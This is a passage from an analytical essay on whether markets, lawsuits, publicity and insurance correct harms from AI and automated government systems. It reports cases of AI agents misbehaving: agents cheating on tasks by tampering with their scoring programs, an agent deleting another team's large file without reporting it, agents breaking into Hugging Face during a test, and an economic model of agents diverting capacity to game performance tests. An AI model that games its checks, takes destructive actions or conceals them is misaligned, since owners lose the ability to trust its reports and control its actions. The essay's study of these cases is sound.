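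Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this reasoning to AI. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his rule that, unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, experiments should go ahead while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. In testimony to Congress, Thierer lists laws that already apply to AI, including those on product defects, recalls, deceptive practices and civil rights. He also thinks that broad rules protect large companies. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because only firms with enough money will get through it. Neil Chilson (2025) of the Abundance Institute similarly told Congress that the best way to increase competition in AI was to remove old regulatory barriers and resist creating new ones.

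Thierer cites Colorado as a state that regulated AI too early. It passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the next year its legislators voted to delay the law because of its costs and confusing provisions. The delay supports his complaint about the drafting, but it also suggests that legislators can correct an early mistake before it does much damage.

The history of drugs gives less support to waiting for markets to correct harms than the Friedmans suggest. American manufacturers began testing medicines before sale after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a badly made drug, killed 107 patients in 1937. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe because an American regulator had held up its approval. In both cases, the industry's losses came after people had already been harmed.

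The argument from Tris also depends on companies trying different things on a small scale, which AI companies often don't do. Many employers screen applicants with the same software, and a single update to ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people within days. OpenAI could quickly withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but by then it had already tested it on a large part of its users.

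Unlike the drug official, who gives too little weight to the harm of delay, companies are prone to give too little weight to the harm of releasing a product too soon. They earn money as soon as they release it, and people who suffer a small or gradual harm may never learn its cause.

### Is liability a market force?

The Friedmans treat the damages paid by thalidomide's makers as a market penalty, and Thierer relies on courts to deal with specific abuses. But liability is a form of public power, since legislators and judges decide what counts as a wrong, who may sue and how much a victim can recover, and the state collects the money if the company refuses to pay. Klein and Leffler therefore leave courts out of their model to see what customers can achieve alone.

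Insurance depends on both profit and law. An insurer that charges a careless company more is acting for profit, but companies need liability insurance only because the law makes them liable. If legislators abolish a type of claim, the premium for it disappears too. American regulators did something close to this for lenders in 2026, when they stopped treating disparate impact as a violation of the main fair-lending rule. Thierer's list of existing laws is therefore a good answer to critics only as long as governments keep and enforce those laws.

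Lawsuits still count towards the returned share, because a profit-maximising company has to consider them. But they aren't evidence that markets would correct the harm if governments left them alone.

### How $30 million of harm becomes a $3 million cost

Three things have to happen before a harm costs the company anything. Someone has to notice it, someone has to trace it to the product, and the company then has to lose money as a result, through lost sales, damages or higher premiums. Multiplying the three gives the returned share:

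returned share = share noticed × share of that traced × share of that recovered

Suppose an AI product does $30 million of harm. People notice half of it, or $15 million, and can trace 40% of that, or $6 million, to the product. If customers and courts then make the company bear half of the traced harm, it loses $3 million, which is 10% of the total harm.

Because the rates at each step multiply, a low rate at any step limits the returned share. Even if courts recovered every traced dollar, that share would rise only to 20%, because people can't sue over harm they haven't noticed or can't trace. Courts could make up for this by awarding five times the victim's loss in the cases that reach them, but they would have to know how many cases they were missing.

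The next table applies the formula to four kinds of harm. The percentages are guesses, meant only to show where the losses occur.

| Harm | Noticed | Traced | Recovered | Returned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping software gets a business customer's accounts wrong | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Someone uses an image generator to make intimate pictures of a person | 90% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| A chatbot's mild flattery makes a family quarrel worse | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
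| A lender's model rejects an applicant whom a fairer model would accept | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |

Markets should correct harms best when the victim is a repeat customer who can see the mistake and knows who made it. They should also work when fixing a mistake is directly profitable, as when a lender such as Upstart finds good borrowers whom its rivals reject. They should work badly for people who aren't customers, and for customers who enjoy what harms them.

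Publicity can be very effective because a journalist or researcher who documents a problem once can make it visible to millions of people.

### Naming companies with biased software

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the clearest tests of the effect of publicity. They gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each person as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

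In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about six months after the first results came out. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
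| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos had presumably heard of the study too, but it had not named them, and their error rates were close to the first group's original ones. The comparison is not an experiment, since the named companies were not chosen at random, and there are no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos. But the drop at all three named companies within months is hard to explain without the publicity. It also suggests that the problem was fairly cheap to fix. The companies could have found it themselves by testing their systems on a few hundred photographs.

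Large gaps can persist where the buyer has other priorities. In December 2025 The Guardian reported on government-commissioned tests of the facial recognition software that British police use to search their national database. At one setting, it produced false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Police leaders had learned of the bias and raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the gap. They reversed the decision after forces complained, because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

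The police bought the software to get leads, and the people it wrongly matched had no say in the purchase. The Home Office said it had bought a newer program that showed no significant bias in tests, so better products were available. Publicity appears to have worked faster on companies that sold to many buyers who cared about their own reputations.

### Leaving a chatbot

Customers who dislike a company's conduct can also leave, and switching between chatbots is easy. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Defense, just after Anthropic fell out with the department over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Campaigners urged people to delete ChatGPT. TechCrunch, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, while Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US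 store.

Even with a 295% increase, the people who deleted the app that day were a small share of its users. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes it each day, about four in 10,000 did so that day. Some of them may have stayed away, but OpenAI's weekly users still grew from the 900 million it had announced in February to 1.2 billion by the autumn.

The protest had an effect within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording meant to rule out surveillance of Americans. Companies may respond to the threat of losing customers long before the losses are large. Switching would then discipline them more than one would expect from the user numbers, at least on subjects that attract headlines.

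Customers can push a company in the wrong direction too, as when their complaints persuaded OpenAI to bring back the more flattering GPT-4o.

### What buyers can learn about AI agents

A business that wants to know which AI agent will do its work honestly can now consult Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched on 1 December 2026. One test, which covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

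The models differ greatly. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
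| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, each act of cheating costs $20 to fix, and agents cheat on real tasks as often as they do in the tests. The best model would cost the company $1,600 a month in repairs and the worst $125,600. A buyer who knows this would pay much more for the better model, so the developer has a direct financial reason to reduce cheating. Klein and Leffler's argument works best in cases like this, where most of the harm falls on the customer.

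The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with that, since both companies sell heavily to businesses that use agents for programming. But the table doesn't show why their agents cheat less, and Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's commercial position cannot be the whole explanation. The tracker is also too new for anyone to know whether buyers will act on it.

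Gray Swan is itself a company, and defenders of markets would expect someone to sell this kind of information. An article at Econlib argues that producers in effect pay certifiers for the use of their good name, which gives certifiers a strong incentive to be careful. Before the tracker, most public data on the safety of AI models came from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA. Ordinary consumers may benefit less. *Free to Choose* reports that after almost fifty years, the two main American consumer-testing organisations had attracted at most 2% of their potential customers. The Friedmans take this as a sign that most people get enough guidance elsewhere, but it could equally mean that people do not realise how useful the testing would be to them.

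Cheating may also be an early sign of more serious misbehavior. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that the same habit could matter far more when the stakes are higher. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. If those later harms fall on outsiders, buyers who want reliable agents for their own purposes will protect other people as well.

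### What share prices reveal

Investors can lose money when a company causes harm, so a fall in its share price is a rough estimate of what the harm will eventually cost the company. Adding lost sales and fines to that estimate would double-count them, because the fall mostly reflects investors' predictions of those losses.

Data breaches have the longest record. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found a smaller fall of about 0.6% after incidents that exposed personal data. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.6% fall is $600 million, enough to pay for a good deal of security. Neither study measured the victims' losses, so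 they don't show what share of the harm the companies bore.

In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had taken data on about 147 million people, most of whom were not its customers. Its shares lost roughly a third of their value within days, then recovered over the next two years. Equifax later agreed to pay up to $700 million in a settlement with regulators and victims, or less than $5 per person affected.

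Investors' reactions to AI are harder to interpret. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake harmed hardly anyone, but investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just added a chatbot to its own search engine. They reacted far more severely to this sign of competitive weakness than they usually do to a data breach. A chief executive who watches the share price would therefore have at least as much reason to worry about releasing a product late as about releasing it carelessly.

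### Lawsuits over chatbots and social media

Lawsuits have changed some products quickly. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose companion app he had used heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. That November the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son's suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the following month.

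These harms were severe enough for families to notice, and the conversations were on record, so lawyers could show a court what the chatbot had written. This makes the harms much easier to trace than the harm to a rejected loan applicant. Proving that a chatbot caused a death is still difficult, and a milder harm, such as months of lost sleep, would rarely justify the expense of a lawsuit.

Social media companies have faced similar claims for longer. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. The larger sum was less than a day of Meta's revenue, but thousands of other claims were pending, and Meta reportedly proposed a settlement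 in August. These costs come many years after the companies designed the features, so they would have had little influence on the design decisions even if someone had predicted them.

Governments also sue when victims can't or don't. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July cybersecurity test in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case could establish how much care a developer owes to outsiders while testing a model, a duty no customer could have imposed because the attack wasn't something OpenAI was selling.

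In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known payment by an AI company so far, to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That came to about $3,000 a book. The claimants could document their loss exactly because the libraries' catalogues listed the titles and copyright law set minimum damages for each violation. Few victims of discrimination or manipulation have comparable records or a legal minimum to claim.

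### Why insurers are pulling back

If courts make AI companies liable, insurers should in theory charge careless companies more, as they do with careless drivers. To do this, they need enough past claims to estimate the risk, and claims that are reasonably independent of one another. Many insurers doubt that AI meets either condition. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026, widely used standard wording has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

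Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from an AI model. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and needs a little more than $10 million to cover them. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive a $1 billion loss. A reader's comment on Nottingham's post about AI companies and profit quotes an industry view that insurers could not afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" of this kind.

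When an insurer excludes AI harms from a policy, the business that uses the AI bears their cost, so it may choose its supplier more carefully. But the exclusion also removes the insurer's inspections and risk-based prices, and it leaves victims without compensation if the business can't pay. A few start-ups now sell AI policies linked to safety audits, though their cover is small compared with the losses that worry the large insurers. Markets are therefore weakest at pricing the rare, widespread failures that could do the most damage.

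### When prices restrain a disobedient agent

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also models widespread failure. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, he asks whether prices can restrain AI agents that disobey the companies using them. Such disobedience is a failure of direct alignment, like Ted's biased résumé program, and is a different problem from a company getting what it wants and harming the public.

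Each company in the model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without writing the software that the owner asked for. It chooses b to

maximise m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the company's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f is the agent's score from the unauthorised task, a score the owner places no value on. The fraction of profits that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that affects every company, is m. If q is the chance of the disaster and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it, then m = 1 − q + ρq.

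Falling wages discourage agents from diverting AI capacity. When agents across the economy divert more, companies have fewer useful AI services for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since each agent also cares about profit, it has more to lose by diverting another unit, so it diverts less than it would have if wages had stayed the same.

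Shared risk works in the opposite direction. A disaster becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity from useful work. Suppose one more unit of useful work would bring in $10. With no risk, an agent that diverts that unit gives up $10 of expected profit. If there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys 90% of output, the expected share of output that survives, m, is 0.55, and the agent gives up only $5.50. The disaster doesn't reduce the agent's test score, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive, which raises the risk further.

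Because of this feedback, the same economy can reach very different outcomes. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. A third outcome, at 35%, is unstable. The chance of disaster is about 14% at the low level and 99% at the high level.

In the model, companies can invest too much in AI if the economy has a single industry, but they can invest too little if it has two. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices that run it. More AI capacity in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Agents in the software industry then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion can fall. In that example, companies invest too little in the device industry, and a tax on AI capacity there would make people worse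 off.

Owners can also pay to check what their agents are doing, but some of the benefit disappears when everyone does it. More useful work raises the demand for labour and therefore wages, which makes useful work less profitable again. Pinter finds that welfare can improve if all companies move a little spending from extra capacity to checking. No single company has enough reason to do so, because the others get most of the reduction in risk.

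To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. Under the AI models' central estimates, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because the AI models assumed low diversion in a world without shared risk, and the economic model added only the feedback. The AI models also proposed 36 scenarios, including two in which the chance of disaster was about 68% and 83%.

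This kind of price discipline protects owners, but it helps the public only when the profitable choice is also good for the public. If a shopping assistant earns its operator more by recommending the sponsored headphones, it will recommend them more reliably the more weight it gives to profit.

### Acemoglu's reply

Acemoglu suggests that governments may need to regulate AI and redirect research towards other uses, because competition alone may not contain its harms. His argument can hold even if markets correct some harms. Competition gives customers more choice, which helps with the unreliable agent and the faulty bookkeeping program. Apple could even profit by limiting other companies' tracking. But a new rival competes for the same paying customers as the existing company, and has no more reason to consider a person whose face is in a database or whose application the software rejected.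 If customers prefer flattery, the rival has a reason to supply more of it. Competition that drives prices down to cost also removes the future profits that make a good reputation worth keeping, according to Klein and Leffler's result.

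## Whether profit is the cause: public and non-profit systems compared

Governments and non-profit organisations also use software that discriminates, monitors people and produces false accusations. Non-profit hospitals, for example, built tools similar to the commercial one that underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the same harms occur where nobody seeks a profit, critics may be wrong to blame the profit motive.

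Such examples can't clear the profit motive by themselves. People who have never smoked also get lung cancer, which shows that smoking is not the only cause but not that it is harmless. Three tests give a better idea of what profit contributes:

- Ownership: does the harm disappear when the system's owner is not a business?
- Money: does the harm grow with the amount of money at stake?
- Incentives: does the harm change when the owner's incentive changes and little else does?

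If a harm persists under a non-commercial owner, profit is not necessary for it, though profit may still be enough to cause it if the harm rises and falls with the money or the incentive.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. A high score suspended the family's payments and sent the case to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score.

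The penalties made small mistakes ruinous. The state paid up to 96% of a poor family's childcare costs in advance, so a family that lost its entitlement could owe tens of thousands of euros. The authorities could reclaim everything over a missing signature. If an alleged fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment by instalments.

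A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families. The exact number of victims is uncertain. The government compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to sources in a newspaper investigation, at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

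No shareholder gained from the accusations, but the tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs. Recovered money became a proxy for detected fraud, and money from a false accusation counted as much as money from a true one. The authorities also faced political pressure. The inquiry criticised members of parliament and journalists for encouraging each other to demand tougher policies, particularly after reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were exploiting the benefits system.

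The model was only part of the problem. The inquiry covered events from 2004, nine years before the model existed, and Amnesty International does not attribute all of the harm to the model.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly earnings evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have claimed benefits while working, and to owe the money back.

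*Accountability and justice*, which made the case for a public inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued under a later government, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

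The main motive for the Robodebt scheme was to save public money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes how far officials went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Private companies played a smaller part. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the government passed some debts to collection agencies that had an incentive to remind people of the penalties for not paying.

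APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that Robodebt was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely by averaging income until November 2019, around the time a court found the scheme unlawful. The scheme achieved little of its expected savings, because the government had to cancel debts, settle a class action and pay for inquiries.

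Averaging is simple arithmetic, so Robodebt is evidence about automated decisions in general and not about AI in particular.

### Michigan's automated fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS from October 2013 that decided many fraud cases without any human review. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of a later review of its first two years:

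| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | False findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

The total matches the state's announcement that it had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases (WKAR, 2017). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an earlier review of about 22,000 cases that the computer alone had decided found an error rate of 93%. People often quote that figure as the error rate for the whole system.

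Michigan had strong financial reasons to look for unemployment fraud. In 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency also expected its new automated system to let it cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. State law set the penalty for fraud at four times the disputed sum, so someone falsely accused over $10,000 of benefits received a bill for $50,000 plus interest. The agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year.

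The contractors had more reason to worry about pleasing the state than about false accusations. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* quotes the vendor as saying that officials suggested turning the system off only when it became "a big enough issue in the papers". The vendor's technology also became a basis for products that other states could buy. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that four claimants who sued the contractors settled for $180,000 in total. That is less than 0.5% of the system's $47 million price.

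### When a budget works like a profit

These harms evidently did not require private ownership. But all three governments hoped to save or recover money, so the cases do not show what happens when nobody has a financial motive. An agency can pursue a budget target much as a company pursues profit, and the people it accuses cannot choose to deal with a different agency.

Suppose an agency is about to collect $1,000 from each of 100 people, 70 of whom are innocent. A human review would cost $5,000 and clear all 70. The review would leave the agency $75,000 worse off, because it would pay $5,000 for the review and give up $70,000 that it had no right to collect. Even if the agency expects to refund the $70,000 later, it saves $5,000 by skipping the review. It has a financial reason to check only if it expects false accusations to cost it more than $75,000 in refunds and compensation.

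Michigan refunded $20.8 million. In 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people whose losses included homes, cars or credit ratings. In 2018 Charette had suggested that compensation closer to $100 million was probably justified. Taxpayers also bear such costs, so the payments do not necessarily discipline the officials responsible. Voters and parliaments can remove those officials, but often too late to help the victims. The Dutch cabinet, for example, resigned in 2021, more than three years after the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of hundreds of families.

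The cases fit the money test, since large recoveries gave each agency a reason to continue, but there is no similar agency without a target to compare them with. Michigan also offers some evidence on incentives. It stopped using MiDAS for computer-only decisions in September 2015, after federal pressure and in the month claimants sued, and legislators later cut the penalty from 400% to 100%.

These cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show whether public systems cause harm more or less often than commercial ones.

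### When the state wants surveillance

Governments can also want a harmful system for political reasons and pay companies to supply it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest in Chinese localities, police purchases of facial recognition, and new software developed by the companies that sold it.

Researchers found that police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, with the largest increase in the following quarter. Prosperous, fast-changing places might have both more unrest and more of these purchases, so the researchers also used local weather to predict unrest, and got a similar result. Weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves suppressed protest.

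The suppliers also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of the contracts, and they do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. But their evidence makes it hard to blame this kind of surveillance on profit alone. The Chinese state wanted control, and would probably have wanted it even if the suppliers had been public laboratories. Profit gave companies a reason to meet that demand and to sell what they developed to others.

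### Apertus, a publicly built model

Switzerland has built a language model without a commercial owner. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and first released it in September 2025. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July. Anyone can inspect the model's training data and code, which makes it far easier to check than the leading commercial models.

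The Swiss AI model Apertus is good evidence that a developer can build a useful model while respecting limits on data. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes that all of its data is licensed for AI. An engineer quoted in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the model uses verifiable public data in line with copyright requirements. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office.

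The developers trained Apertus on an existing public supercomputer that runs on hydropower. This shows that training a model of this size does not require a new data centre or fossil fuels. It shows less about the energy needed to serve a billion people or train much larger models.

The project is small by commercial standards. Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company that helped pay for it, estimates the public investment in Apertus and related models at over 10 million hours of AI chip use. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, 10 million hours would cost $30 million, about as much as Anthropic earned every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

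Apertus also lags in capability. Its largest version does much worse than similarly sized downloadable models at programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. Liip, a Zurich agency, found version 1.5 better but had still not used it in client projects. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

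The lack of a profit motive does not explain all of this gap. Apertus was built with less money and computing power than the leading commercial models, and its developers accepted stricter limits on data. A public project with more money might do better, though it would have to compete with hospitals and schools for funding.

Public ownership has not removed bias either. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Models trained on similar texts may learn similar prejudices regardless of who owns them.

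### Blaming capitalism, or growth

Schneier praises Apertus in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He classes AI's tendency to mix up facts and fall for simple tricks as a problem of technology. He classes who benefits from AI, who bears its energy costs and the taking of publishers' content as problems of capitalism, because they depend on companies' incentives. He quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism".

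The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because better engineering can make a model more accurate but will not make a company pay for its neighbours' higher electricity bills. Schneier therefore wants companies to bear their energy and environmental costs. He prefers higher taxes on profits and stronger antitrust enforcement to a pause in AI research.

Flattery is harder to classify. Schneier treats it as a technological problem that developers have chosen not to prioritise, but they may have done so partly because users like flattery. Chiang's remark also leaves out many fears that are not mainly about capitalism, such as the fear of being falsely accused by a benefits agency or watched by the police. An AI agent that disobeys its owner could be dangerous under any economic system.

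O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further than Schneier and blame an economy organised around endless growth. They argue that if the economy does not serve human wellbeing and the environment, AI developed within it is unlikely to do so. Their remedies include capping energy use, taxing environmental damage, and turning the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or running it through an international laboratory.

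The theory of proxies supports one of their proposals, which is that societies should meet several goals well enough instead of maximising one. In the earlier example of a social media feed, welfare was highest when the designers stopped partway.

The paper's central claim has less support. It argues that building advanced AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue exponential growth, but developers train language models to predict text and satisfy raters, not to raise national income. The paper also does not compare AI built in a growth-oriented economy with AI built in any other kind. Growth is also a different goal from profit. The Soviet Union had little private profit but pursued both growth and military power, and in 1979 anthrax from its secret weapons programme killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk. This example weakens the case against profit in particular, but not necessarily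 the case against growth.

Changing who owns AI laboratories may achieve less than O'Neill and colleagues hope. OpenAI began as a charity and still came to depend on investors. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could help societies distribute goods by need instead of price, because it could handle the enormous calculations required. The problem in the Netherlands was slow action rather than difficult calculations. Four government advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble, and the authorities were slow to respond.

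### A hospital with an AI assistant

Schneier imagines an AI assistant that could give doctors more time with their patients, or let managers assign one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. He argues that market incentives determine which happens.

A less extreme version makes the choice easier to examine. Suppose a hospital has ten doctors who each work 40 hours a week and spend eight of them on paperwork. If AI takes over the paperwork, the hospital has three main options:

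- keep all ten doctors and give each patient 25% more time
- keep all ten and treat 25% more patients
- dismiss two and give the same patients the same time as before, saving $500,000 a year if each doctor costs $250,000

A for-profit hospital will offer longer appointments if they bring in enough extra income to cover their added cost. It probably won't if insurers pay the same fee for short and long visits and patients can't judge what a longer one is worth. If it has a long waiting list and earns a fee for each patient, it may profit most by treating more people.

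A public hospital could make the same decisions. If the government cuts its budget by $500,000, the hospital may dismiss the two doctors even though nobody earns a profit. Michigan's agency planned its new computer system partly to reduce its staff. Ownership may therefore matter less than the hospital's budget and how it is paid. Changes in these are the kind that the incentive test is meant to identify.

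O'Neill and colleagues would favour shorter working hours. All ten doctors could work 32 hours a week and give patients as much time as before. But if their pay stayed the same, taxpayers or patients would have to give up the $500,000 saving. That might be worthwhile, but dismissing two doctors is not always worse for the public, because the money could pay for nurses who do more for patients than shorter hours would.

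### Imperfect markets and imperfect governments

Public choice economists apply the same assumptions about self-interest to politicians and officials as to companies. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz argued that the useful comparison is between arrangements that could actually exist. He criticised the "nirvana" approach, in which an economist compares a real market with an ideal and concludes from the market's shortcomings that the government should step in.

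Suppose the earlier $4 million safety test prevents $20 million of harm from a dangerous AI product but none from a safe one. As before, companies bear only 10% of the harm and skip the test. A regulator that can't tell which products are dangerous requires the test for all of them, at a cost of $400 million per 100 products. If 30 of the 100 are dangerous, the rule prevents $600 million of harm and leaves society $200 million better off. If only ten are dangerous, it prevents $200 million of harm and leaves society $200 million worse off. The market fails in both cases, but the rule is an improvement only if more than one product in five is dangerous.

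Regulators may also end up serving the companies they oversee. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the economist Sebastien Laye warns that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the largest AI companies for help, then write rules that keep smaller rivals out. He compares this with American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which he thinks entrenched the big banks. Laye still sees a role for government, and he supports independent auditors and public investment in computing power. He notes that the largest firms also lobby for lighter rules.

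The benefits scandals bear more directly on proposals to nationalise AI than on proposals to regulate it, because the governments of the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan ran the systems themselves. Officials who regulate someone else's system have different incentives, since they do not collect the money from a false accusation. Other public bodies also helped to end the abuses, including a federal court in Australia and the US federal government in Michigan. But such checks can fail for years. The highest Dutch administrative court kept approving the "all or nothing" recovery of benefits after its disastrous effects were known.

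### Where profit is enough

The best evidence that profit can cause harm comes from the earlier experiments with sponsored books and flights. Researchers changed a chatbot's instructions but not the model, and sponsored products did much better under the commercial instructions. A website that earns commissions has an obvious reason to use such instructions.

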